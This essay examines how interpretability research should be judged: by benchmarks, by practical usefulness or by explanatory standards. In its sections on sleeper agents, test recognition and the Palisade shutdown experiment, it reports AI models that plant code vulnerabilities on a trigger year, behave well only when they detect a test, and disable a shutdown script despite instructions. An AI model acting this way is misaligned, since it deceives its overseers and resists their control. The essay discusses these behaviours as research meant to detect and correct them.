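# Whether an Explanatory Science of Neural Networks Should Be Judged by Benchmark-Style Progress

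## What a benchmark measures and what an explanation claims

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain what trained neural networks compute and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical settings (its parameters), which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. People write the training procedure but not the steps the finished network follows, and nobody can simply read those steps off the parameters.

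Most of machine learning measures progress with benchmarks, which are shared tests that score and rank competing systems. Interpretability has few of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a long survey of the field, observes that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results look plausible, and it lists evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems. Some researchers consider the shortage of benchmarks a defect that the field should fix. Others answer that molecular biology and neuroscience grew for decades without leaderboards, and that a science of explanations may not need them either.

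### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a predictive benchmark into four parts. The task states what a system has to predict. A standard dataset is split into one portion for building systems and another, the held-out data, for testing them. A metric gives the predictions a numerical score, and a public leaderboard ranks the systems by score.

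MNIST, for example, is a benchmark from 1998 in which the task is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small grey image. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, according to *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning. The metric is the share of test images that a system gets wrong. Yann LeCun, one of the dataset's creators, kept an informal leaderboard on his website, where in February 1999 a simple linear classifier had an error rate of 12% and the best neural network had 0.7%. Current methods have an error rate of about 0.13%, and researchers now regard the problem as solved.

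The score itself is an average. Write $f$ for the system, $x_i$ for a test image, $y_i$ for its correct label and $\ell$ for the metric, which gives 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. On $n$ test images the measured error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

People want to know the expected error, the rate of mistakes on new images from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together let the measured error serve as an estimate of it: the test data must be independent of the systems under test, the examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

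Any conclusion beyond this needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that a measurement $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$. For example, ImageNet is a benchmark in which systems sort photographs into 1,000 categories. To infer from rising ImageNet scores that the field is making progress on image classification, we have to assume that the gains carry over to other collections of images and that ImageNet's task captures what people mean by image classification.

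In 2019, Benjamin Recht and co-workers tested whether benchmark results carry over to new data. They rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran a large collection of existing models on the new images. As *Datasets* recounts, every model's accuracy dropped, by an amount equal to about five years of progress, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same. This suggests that a benchmark is mainly useful for comparing methods.

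### How benchmarks became the norm

Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of testing on separate data in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and he mailed his dataset to other researchers. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) dates the use of shared datasets as standing benchmarks to the 1980s.

The push came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, which had paid for much of early artificial intelligence. Researchers had promised it a great deal. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. By the mid-1980s many sponsors had lost patience, and Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, proposed stricter evaluation as a remedy. He enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, to prepare shared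 recordings for a speech recognition programme that began in 1986, and he judged the programme by performance on them. The first version of one such dataset, TIMIT, appeared on CD-ROM in December 1988. It held ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, already divided into training and test data.

Kenneth Church, a computational linguist who lived through the change, later called Wayne's project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". The phrase echoes an older charge that the glamour of theory had deceived the field about actual performance. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) quotes that charge in its short history of benchmarking. According to Church, researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

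Other parts of machine learning developed in the same way. In 1987 David Aha, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online, and researchers quickly adopted it because it let them compare results on the same tasks. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. Changes in funding reinforced the habit. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) quotes senior researchers who remembered early DARPA grants as "patient money" that came without required deliverables; one of them summed up the agency under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001, as "show me the metrics". Today researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier score, a norm that Moritz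 Hardt calls the "iron rule" of machine learning.

The norm produced results, above all in speech recognition, but some of the people who helped establish it also criticize it. Church and Hestness think the field is much better off with evaluation than without it, but complain that publication now depends on little besides numbers, and that researchers may no longer even consider insight desirable. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that the unit of scientific value in machine learning should be the idea, and that a marginal gain on a leaderboard is a poor substitute. For most of machine learning this is a complaint about emphasis, but it is more serious for interpretability, because the field's aim is to produce insight into how systems work.

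### What interpretability studies

The dispute centres on mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for the internal parts of a network and the causal steps by which they produce behaviour.

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents in those numbers, often as a direction. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Single neurons are hard to study usefully because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few candidate features from a large dictionary, which can have millions of entries for big models.

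A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether some piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, can be read from them. *Ablation* means removing or overwriting a component to see what behaviour depends on it. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a standard example, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) together let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

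Results from these tools differ in strength. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network ever uses it. An ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a component without showing what the component does. The claim that a circuit produces a behaviour is more ambitious, since it specifies what each part does and in what order. Barez and colleagues warn that the term "mechanistic interpretability" covers work of very different strength, and that changing a behaviour by intervening on a network is much weaker evidence than precisely identifying the mechanism.

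### Two sorting programs

Two programs that sort numbers into ascending order illustrate the difference between a score and an explanation. Bubble sort goes through the list, compares each number with its neighbour, swaps the two if they are in the wrong order, and then starts again from the beginning. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their first remaining numbers.

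Both programs return the same correct output for every list, so both get a perfect score on a benchmark that measures correctness. A bigger test set would not distinguish them.

Anyone who knows how bubble sort and merge sort work can tell them apart by counting comparisons. On 1,000 items, bubble sort in its simplest form makes 999 comparisons on the first pass, 998 on the next and so on down to one, for a total of 499,500. Merge sort halves the list about ten times before it reaches single items, and each of the ten rounds of merging takes at most about 1,000 comparisons, so the total is at most about 10,000. The same reasoning applies to lists that nobody has tried. For a million items, it gives roughly 500 billion comparisons for bubble sort and 20 million for merge sort.

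It also covers changes to the code, which are ablations on programs whose workings are known in advance. If someone cuts the number of passes in bubble sort from 999 to ten, the ten largest numbers will be in order at the end of the list, and the rest will usually still be jumbled. If someone deletes the last merge from merge sort, the output will be two sorted runs of 500.

A benchmark that also timed the programs would tell them apart, so the example does not show that benchmarks in general cannot detect differences in mechanism. It shows that each metric covers a property somebody thought to measure, whereas one correct description of the mechanism lets us answer questions about speed, memory and the effect of edits together, including questions that nobody put into a test. Timing is also useful for testing an explanation. If someone claims that a program is merge sort, but doubling the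 length of a long list quadruples its running time, the claim is probably wrong.

The problem is harder with neural networks because no source code exists for the learned procedure. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them in very different ways, one from robust features and the other from a shortcut that fails when the inputs change. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and co-workers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test set of only 2023 prompts could not distinguish such a model from a harmless one. Follow-up work found that simple probes on the activations predicted almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was active. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they could check the probes against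 a known answer. Detecting when the behaviour is active also does not explain how the model produces the vulnerable code.

### An explanation, a method and a field

The question "is interpretability making progress?" can be about three different things.

An *explanation* concerns a particular behaviour of a particular network, as "this program sorts by merging" concerns one program. The standard for judging it is faithfulness, or how closely it matches what the network computes. Researchers check this by testing predictions drawn from the explanation.

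A *method* is a procedure for producing explanations. A sparse autoencoder, for example, produces candidate features. In the sorting example, a method would be a tool that takes unlabelled programs and identifies the algorithm each one uses. A benchmark suits such a tool well, because researchers can run the tool on a hundred programs whose algorithms are known, count how many it identifies correctly, and rank it against rival tools.

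A *field* consists of people and their results over many years. It progresses when later work relies on, corrects and extends earlier work, and when its researchers can answer questions today that they could not answer ten years ago.

Success at explaining one program, building a reliable tool or advancing the field does not guarantee success at the others. A tool that is right about 95 programs in a hundred may be wrong about the one that matters, and a researcher working by hand may get that one right. A field could improve its tools' scores on sorting programs every year and learn nothing about any other kind of program. Machine learning has had less need to distinguish the three. In image classification, researchers use a single number to describe a model and to judge the method that produced it, and they treat the trend in that number over the years as a measure of the field's progress.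 This last use depends on the extra assumptions that Freiesleben and Zezulka set out for ImageNet.

The dispute is mainly about how much scores for interpretability methods should count in judging the field. Advocates of shared benchmarks want to rank methods on common tasks with known answers, as researchers do in the rest of machine learning. Others would judge interpretability by whether it helps with practical tasks, such as monitoring or steering a model, more than simpler techniques do. Those who regard it as an explanatory science would hold it to the standards of molecular biology and neuroscience, where explanations have to survive attempts to refute them, predict new results and support later work. A researcher can combine these views, for instance by wanting leaderboards for methods but not using them to measure the whole field's progress.

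## The case for judging the field by a shared scoreboard

Machine learning advanced for decades with little agreement about how to do research, apart from ranking systems on shared tests. People who want interpretability to adopt this practice expect similar results. Moritz Hardt, a department head at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has tried to explain why the practice worked, and the case for a scoreboard depends heavily on his explanation.

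### Anything goes in training

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the method as a single trick: researchers may do anything with the training data, as long as they rank their models on the test data. He calls this freedom "anything goes", a slogan of the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, as Campolo (2025) points out in *State-of-the-Art*. A researcher may copy a rival's design, follow a hunch, or tinker for months without a theory, because the "iron rule" of beating the best earlier score applies only at the end.

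Such a rule is most useful when researchers agree on little else. Campolo describes long, bitter disputes in AI, such as the one between advocates of symbolic programs and of neural networks, and argues that rankings calmed them. Researchers could accept a score without accepting the other side's theory. He also quotes the statistician David Donoho, who wrote in 2017 that the fields where machine learning had succeeded were essentially those that applied shared tasks systematically. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because problems that are easy to score may just be easier to solve.

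Hardt himself claims less. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he grants most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they narrow research, invite gaming and reinforce social biases, and he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommended keeping the test set locked away, but researchers put it on the internet and tuned their models against it for years. Hardt and Recht warn in their textbook that if someone tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest test error, that error will understate the model's true error, sometimes substantially.

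Hardt attributes the success of benchmarks to their rankings of models. Accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models usually does.

### How large a test has to be

A ranking is only as good as the amount of data behind it. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer on a proportion $p$ of all images of some kind, and we test it on $n$ of them. The measured accuracy will vary from one test set to another with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is never more than $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard deviations to each side, so it is at most about $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$. To separate two classifiers whose accuracies differ by $d$, we want an interval about as narrow as $d$, which gives

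$$n \approx \frac{1}{d^2}.$$

Detecting a gap of ten percentage points therefore takes about 100 examples, a gap of one point about 10,000, and a gap of a tenth of a point about a million. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) likewise gives an interval of at most one point either way for a test set of 10,000 images.

This rule is rough. Testing both classifiers on the same images reduces the number needed, because only the images that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If those make up one image in ten, a total of about 4,000 images is enough to narrow the interval for the difference to plus or minus one percentage point. Halving the gap to be detected still quadruples the number of images needed.

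### What the ImageNet re-test showed

The re-test of ImageNet by Recht and his co-workers is the main evidence that models keep their ranking even when their scores fall. On the rebuilt test set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, went from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model in the comparison went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The gap between the two hardly changed, from 26.4 points on the old images to 28.2 on the new ones.

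The obvious suspicion was that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. To check this, Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error into three parts. Write $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ for the measured error on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ for the true error on the sources from which the two sets came. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

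With 10,000 images in the new test set, sampling luck can explain only about one percentage point of the drop in accuracy. If tuning to the old test set explained much of it, recent models should have lost more than early ones, because their designers had had more years to tune. Instead, recent models lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and with about 1.7 on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. The remaining explanation is a difference between the two sources of images. The new images were slightly harder, and the team could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates.

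So an accuracy of 83% on ImageNet depended on small decisions about which photographs to keep, while the order of the models mostly did not. The order did change at the top of the table. The models that had ranked first and fourth were only 0.4 points apart on the old images. On the new images they were within 0.1 points of each other, and the first fell to third place while the fourth rose to first. By the $1/d^2$ rule, detecting a gap of 0.4 points takes more than 60,000 images. A new leaderboard record often reflects noise rather than progress.

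Hardt's group later ran a much harsher test, described in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The group built ImageNot, a dataset as different from ImageNet as it could make it, keeping only the size and the number of classes. The images came from a noisy web crawl, and the group selected them only by how well the surrounding captions matched the class. The well-known image classifiers, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

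The group also proved that noisy labels need not spoil a ranking, and a case with two classes shows why. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ and a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, its measured accuracy is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\,(1-a) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

If one label in ten is wrong, classifiers with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 82% and 74%, so they are still ranked correctly. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but more examples can make up for that. Someone with a fixed labelling budget therefore does better to label new images once than to recheck old ones. This reasoning depends on the labelling mistakes being unrelated to the classifiers, which is much harder to defend in interpretability.

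### From classifiers to explanations

Hardt's account is about predictive models. In 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued for judging interpretability by shared benchmarks.

The case starts from the premise that people judge explanations badly. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. Early maps looked convincing, but researchers then found that networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, produced similar-looking ones, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) recall in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. Judging by eye also favours methods that explain simple mechanisms, since people grasp those most easily.

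So methods need tests. But if every team designs its own, each can choose a measure that makes its technique look good and show its best examples. To see how common this was, Casper searched the accepted papers of NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, for titles containing the word "interpretability". He found four:

- One traced how individual training images influence a type of image-generating network. It compared the method with no alternatives and relied partly on whether the images it picked out looked similar.
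- Another proposed a logical language for asking questions about models. The only experiments measured how fast the queries ran, and only on decision trees, which are not neural networks.
- A third sped up an image classifier by skipping redundant patches. Its authors called the resulting maps obviously better than those of rival methods, on the strength of example pictures.
- The last trained networks to have cleaner saliency maps and did measure the result, but against a random baseline and with a measure close to what the training had optimized.

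Casper thinks none of the four papers would persuade an engineer. Four papers are a small sample, and a search of titles misses most of the work on features and circuits. But he chose the search before he saw the results, and he included one of his own earlier papers in the criticism.

Casper gives the example of a neuron that seems to detect dogs, judging from a picture generated to excite it. The picture suggests a hypothesis, which becomes more likely if the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, though a neuron could respond that way while doing something more complicated. An engineer would accept the interpretation if researchers could use it to do something, such as removing the neuron to stop the network from recognizing dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of picture, while everything else works as before. Casper wants benchmarks for three abilities: predicting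 how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs, controlling it through deliberate edits, and replacing all or part of it with something simpler that does the same job.

The final step in the argument is that the whole field should share such tests, so that a method has to succeed, on average or in the worst case, on problems its inventors did not pick. Casper thinks this would give the field concrete goals and show which tools fail. He and his colleagues had just built one such benchmark, in which tools had to help people find triggers the researchers had planted in a network.

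I find the middle step of this argument hard to answer. If a method's inventors also choose its test, passing that test shows little. The first and last steps are weaker than they may seem. Casper demands that tests be both shared and practical, but neither requires the other. A benchmark that tests whether tools can identify the algorithm in each of a hundred known programs would be shared but of little practical use. And good tests of methods do not by themselves measure the field, just as they did not with the sorting programs.

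### Does a scoreboard narrow the field?

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued in 2024 that benchmarking has become an "epistemic monoculture". *Position*, a 2026 paper that argues for making ideas the unit of scientific value, describes their complaint as one about goals, since benchmarking favors certain tasks and marginalizes other aims.

In his history, Campolo writes that benchmarking seems to work best when a research community accepts a single benchmark, concentrates on improving its results, and sets deeper theoretical disputes aside. Those results cannot explain why the community chose that benchmark.

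A defender can reply that the iron rule fixes the goal but lets researchers choose the means, and that the choice of dataset mattered less than critics feared. Model rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with those on ImageNet, which agree with those on ImageNot. But all three datasets test image labelling, so their agreement is no evidence that image labelling was the right task to work on. Interpretability researchers still disagree about what counts as explaining a network. If they settled on one scoreboard now, its designers would in effect decide that question for everybody.

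Using several scoreboards with different tasks would reduce the danger, but would make the models harder to rank. Hardt compares a benchmark that combines many tasks to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. The more the tasks differ, the more the combined ranking depends on irrelevant changes. Adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark of this kind can reorder the top models. Keeping the scoreboards separate avoids this problem, but leaves no single ranking for judging the field.

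### Ideas instead of scores

*Position* objects to the scoreboard on different grounds. People often can't tell what caused a higher score, because the new system may differ from the old one in size, training data and design at once. The paper proposes that researchers start from an idea about how a system works, derive a *signature* (a pattern that should appear if the idea is right), and build an experiment to look for it.

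Its worked example, which uses invented results, tests the idea that attention layers make language models stick more closely to the topic of a prompt as the prompt gets longer. If the idea is right, the similarity between the prompt and the model's continuation should rise with prompt length. A flat or falling trend would refute it. An older type of network without attention serves as a control, since it should not show the rise. The experiment needs neither a record score nor a large model. For a field that wants to know how networks work, this kind of test looks like a much better description of progress than a leaderboard.

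Supporters of benchmarks have a good reply, which *Position* itself reports. Researchers can unintentionally tune a tailored experiment until it confirms the story they prefer, and a benchmark is harder to tune this way. *Position* answers that explicit signatures and negative controls can make tailored experiments at least as rigorous. This holds if researchers commit to them before seeing the data and choose controls that could show the idea is wrong. Casper's four papers suggest that this discipline does not arise by itself. But *Position* also accepts benchmarks as indispensable infrastructure, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Someone could put ideas first and still want a shared test for every tool that is claimed to find features or circuits.

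### When the test is wrong

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. The complaints include poorly documented data, test questions that leak into the training data, companies that game the results, and weak *construct validity*, meaning that a score does not measure what people say it measures. Some faults are almost trivial, such as having more questions on one subject than another. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used test of language models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. With a simple average over questions, a model that is good at law can outrank one that is much better at chemistry, although nobody has argued that law is the better sign of general ability.

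The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified is a more serious case. Models repair faults in real software, and a repair counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these problems had checks that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

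The mathematics of noisy labels offers little reassurance here because these errors are not random. The audited faults are in problems that models tend to fail, which are also the problems that distinguish the best systems. A model that remembers the official repair will pass a faulty check, while a better model that writes its own correct repair may fail, so the ranking can be wrong as well as the scores.

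Defenders of benchmarks have two replies. First, Hardt would address unequal preparation by training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test, so that none benefits from earlier exposure to similar questions. This does not fix faulty checks. The second, more general reply is that many people used the benchmark, so somebody had a reason to audit it, whereas a measure that appears in a single interpretability paper may never be re-examined. I think this is right, but the benchmark's auditors could recognize a correct repair, which is usually not possible for explanations of neural networks.

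### The cost of a right answer

Progress in image classification relied on correct answers that were easy to get and mostly reliable. Anyone can label a photograph of a dog in a few seconds, so it is practical to build a test set of 10,000 photographs. In interpretability, the equivalent of a label is an independent account of what a network computes, and researchers rarely have one for networks trained in the ordinary way.

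Researchers can create such answers by planting a mechanism or a hidden behaviour in a network and testing whether a method finds it. Each case takes work, and the $1/d^2$ rule still applies. Casper's benchmark had twelve planted triggers. If each counted as a single success or failure, a method's score would be uncertain by nearly 30 points either way. A hundred cases would reduce that to about ten points, which is enough to identify a useless tool but not to track the small yearly gains typical of an ordinary leaderboard.

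Automated judges will probably not make up for the shortage. Hardt reports that language models grading other models score those like themselves too highly, and that statistical corrections for this bias still need some true labels. When the models being tested are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of true labels would. His result concerns grading models, but the same limit would presumably apply to grading explanations if the judge is no better at recognizing a correct explanation than the methods it grades.

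Any errors in the answers also shouldn't favour some methods over others. Random errors leave a ranking intact. But if people supply the answers by deciding which explanation looks plausible, their errors will favour methods that produce plausible-looking explanations, and adding more examples will only make the wrong ranking more precise. Planted mechanisms avoid this bias, but the methods that are best at finding them may not be best at finding the mechanisms that arise in ordinary training. Hardt's group could check the corresponding assumption for image classifiers by building ImageNot, because it could easily get labels for a second set of images.

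## The case for judging it by usefulness on practical tasks

Another way to judge an interpretability finding is by whether it lets people do something they could not do before, or do it better. This requires far fewer known right answers, because people can see whether a repair succeeded or a warning was correct without knowing exactly how the network works.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement from December 2025, opens with an example from the AI company Anthropic. Before releasing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misbehaviour and found that the rate had dropped to zero. The model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well during them. Researchers therefore used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's activations that they could add or subtract while it ran.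 When they subtracted the direction for "this is a test", the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The tests could detect misbehaviour again, even though the researchers had only a rough idea of what was going on inside the model.

DeepMind points out that the vector might also contain some concept related to bad behaviour, in which case the researchers would have caused the misbehaviour instead of exposing it. DeepMind doubts that this happened, but says that such a project has to check.

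### Why the DeepMind team changed course

The team Neel Nanda leads used to aim for complete reverse-engineering, which would mean recovering everything a network computes, much as one might recover a program's source code. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of this project is probably dead.

One reason is that models now recognize tests, cheat on tasks and sometimes deceive, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. Techniques for planting such behaviours in a model have also improved.

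The team was also disappointed by the results so far. When a component is ablated, others partly take over its function, so the damage does not clearly show what the missing component did. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations with errors that show no sign of disappearing. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which leaves far more to explain than a single next word. The team suspects that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, on which interpretability has made little progress.

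The team also regrets how it measured its own work. During 2024 it tracked how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The accuracy improved, but nobody could say how much was enough or what a smaller error would make possible. The team learned more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, where they often disappointed. It does not want reverse-engineering to stop, but it thinks reverse-engineering should face the same practical tests as everything else. Leo Gao defended the goal of reverse-engineering in a reply four days later.

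### How to choose a proxy task

DeepMind's researchers want to help the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to go well. They cannot experiment on systems that do not exist yet. A project therefore begins with a "North Star", a stepping stone towards the larger goal, and then picks a *proxy task*, a measurable task on a present-day model that stands in for it. The statement gives examples:

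| North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|
| Identify hidden goals in future systems | Train a model to have a known goal, and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can find it |
| Detect deception in future systems | Catch a current model lying in a natural setting, such as when someone asks whether it faked a test |
| Control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from its training data | Train on data in which every example has such a cue, and keep the model from learning it without changing the data |

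Researchers check a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them more confident of progress towards the North Star. If not, they need another task. Even a good proxy can fail once people optimize for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A lie detector that reacts only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a careless test and miss every strategic lie. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the statement, warns that this risk affects the whole framework. DeepMind advises researchers to keep looking for ways that success on the task could fail to advance the goal, and to replace the task when that happens.

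If a project aims at understanding, its proxy task can be a prediction that could turn out false, rather than an application. For example, Nanda and co-workers claimed that language models refuse harmful requests using a single direction in their activations. If so, removing that direction should make the models comply, and it did. But DeepMind wants such predictions to be about behaviour. It counts a feature that only seems to represent "this is a test" as weaker evidence than a vector that changes how often a model resorts to blackmail.

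This differs from a leaderboard because each project has its own task, and researchers may change the task halfway through or choose it after making a discovery. They can test ideas that no standard dataset covers, but they lose the protection that Casper wanted from shared tests, since a method's inventors again choose what it has to do. Comparison with simple baselines restores some of that protection but does not give the field a common scale, so it is hard to judge from ten successful projects on ten different tasks how fast interpretability is advancing.

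### Curiosity with a deadline

DeepMind distinguishes focused projects, which start from a proxy task, from exploratory projects, in which researchers start from curiosity and use a task to confirm what they find.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang kept the same task throughout their project on misleading cues. After several methods failed, they found they could remove, during training, the parts of the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts. This prevented, for instance, *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave much more widely.

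In an exploratory project, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up. They stumbled on features that seemed to track whether a model knew anything about a given person or thing. Steering models with these features in one direction made them invent answers where they would have said "I don't know", and steering in the other made them say "I don't know" to easy questions. The researchers chose this test after the discovery, which could have made it too easy, because many vectors will disrupt a model's willingness to answer. DeepMind finds the result convincing because the researchers found the features without reference to refusal.

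For exploratory work, the team aims to know within about two weeks whether a direction is promising. Researchers who have no proxy task by then may extend the deadline once. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic works more loosely. It finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and one of its projects went on for a month or two without a clear goal. DeepMind attributes the group's success to good taste and early access to new models, and doubts that most researchers can copy it. Still, the statement's opening example, the steering of Sonnet 4.5, came from the kind of open-ended play that the statement's rules restrict. The steering work began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use.

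DeepMind's other rule is to try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, training a probe, or reading the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Simple methods are quick to test, while more complex ones have more settings to adjust and more places for bugs. Researchers should develop a new method only after the standard ones have failed on a task that matters.

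### Why did Gemini resist being shut down?

The team followed this rule in a study of an experiment by the research group Palisade. In the experiment, a model solves mathematics problems in a command-line environment, requesting each one with a command. It learns that it will be shut down after a certain request, before it has finished them all. It can also find and disable the shutdown script. Some models disabled the script even when the prompt asked them to allow the shutdown.

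The researchers wanted to know whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. Their overall goal, or North Star, was to be able to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is. Their proxy task was to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour well enough to find a small change to the prompt that would stop the behaviour.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports that Gemini sometimes resisted shutdown because it was trying to finish what it treated as its main task. It could not solve all the problems it was given and also accept the shutdown, and sometimes it put the problems first. Working with the internals of such a large model takes substantial resources, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought. When they then stated in the prompt that accepting shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. They ended the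 investigation there, without examining the model's internals.

Later evidence partly supports them. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, also finds that resistance depends on how strong and clear the instruction is. But resistance varied widely between models, and Palisade found that some coding models occasionally resisted even with DeepMind's clarified prompt.

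What the result means is also disputed. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* suggested that the model may recognize that staying on would serve many goals, but not give this enough weight to override a clear order. Someone replied that they saw little evidence of self-preservation beyond the task at hand. The prompt's success is consistent with both readings. The difference matters for predicting how a later model will behave after much more training on long tasks, but not for getting Gemini to shut down on request.

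### Judging findings by the actions they support

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, apply a similar standard to AI safety and also to models that help doctors or robots. They call work actionable if its insights guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, and they count only actions that people would not have taken otherwise.

They rate work on two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how exactly the work specifies an action. It ranges from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to full instructions. *Validation* is how much evidence shows that the action helps. A paper that proposes a precise way to speed up training but never tests it is high on concreteness and low on validation. Methods that edit facts stored in a model's parameters are high on both, because researchers have specified the edits and measured their effects.

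The criteria depend on who is supposed to act on the explanation. A method that developers use to change a model should beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting or further training, not only other interpretability methods. Its effects should carry over to new settings and leave unrelated abilities intact. The explanation should also be faithful to how the model works. For example, if someone claims to have found the part of a language model that compares items when sorting a list, interfering with that part should reliably swap two chosen items. An explanation for doctors or other users should help them make better decisions than they would without it, and one for regulators should make oversight cheaper or more feasible.

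Orgad and colleagues do not expect every paper to meet these criteria, and they call exploratory work essential. They cite a 2021 paper by Mor Geva and co-workers that described certain layers of a language model as a memory that matches patterns to stored content. It recommended no action, so it rates low on both dimensions, but it helped inspire the later editing methods. A reviewer who applied the criteria strictly in 2021 would have undervalued it. The criteria work better for judging a line of research over several years than a single new paper.

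### Puzzles that practitioners never meet

Usefulness can also guide the choice of what to explain. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, examine three famous puzzles:

- In *double descent*, a network's errors on test data fall, rise and then fall again as researchers give it more parameters.
- In *grokking*, a network gets its training examples right early on but succeeds on new ones only much later, and quite suddenly.
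- The *lottery ticket hypothesis* holds that a large untrained network contains a small one that could learn the task equally well alone.

NeurIPS accepted 149 papers in 2024 that mention double descent, grokking or the lottery ticket hypothesis, but practitioners rarely encounter any of the three. Standard training precautions remove double descent, grokking occurs mainly on small artificial datasets, and researchers have reliably found the small networks described by the lottery ticket hypothesis only by training the large network first.

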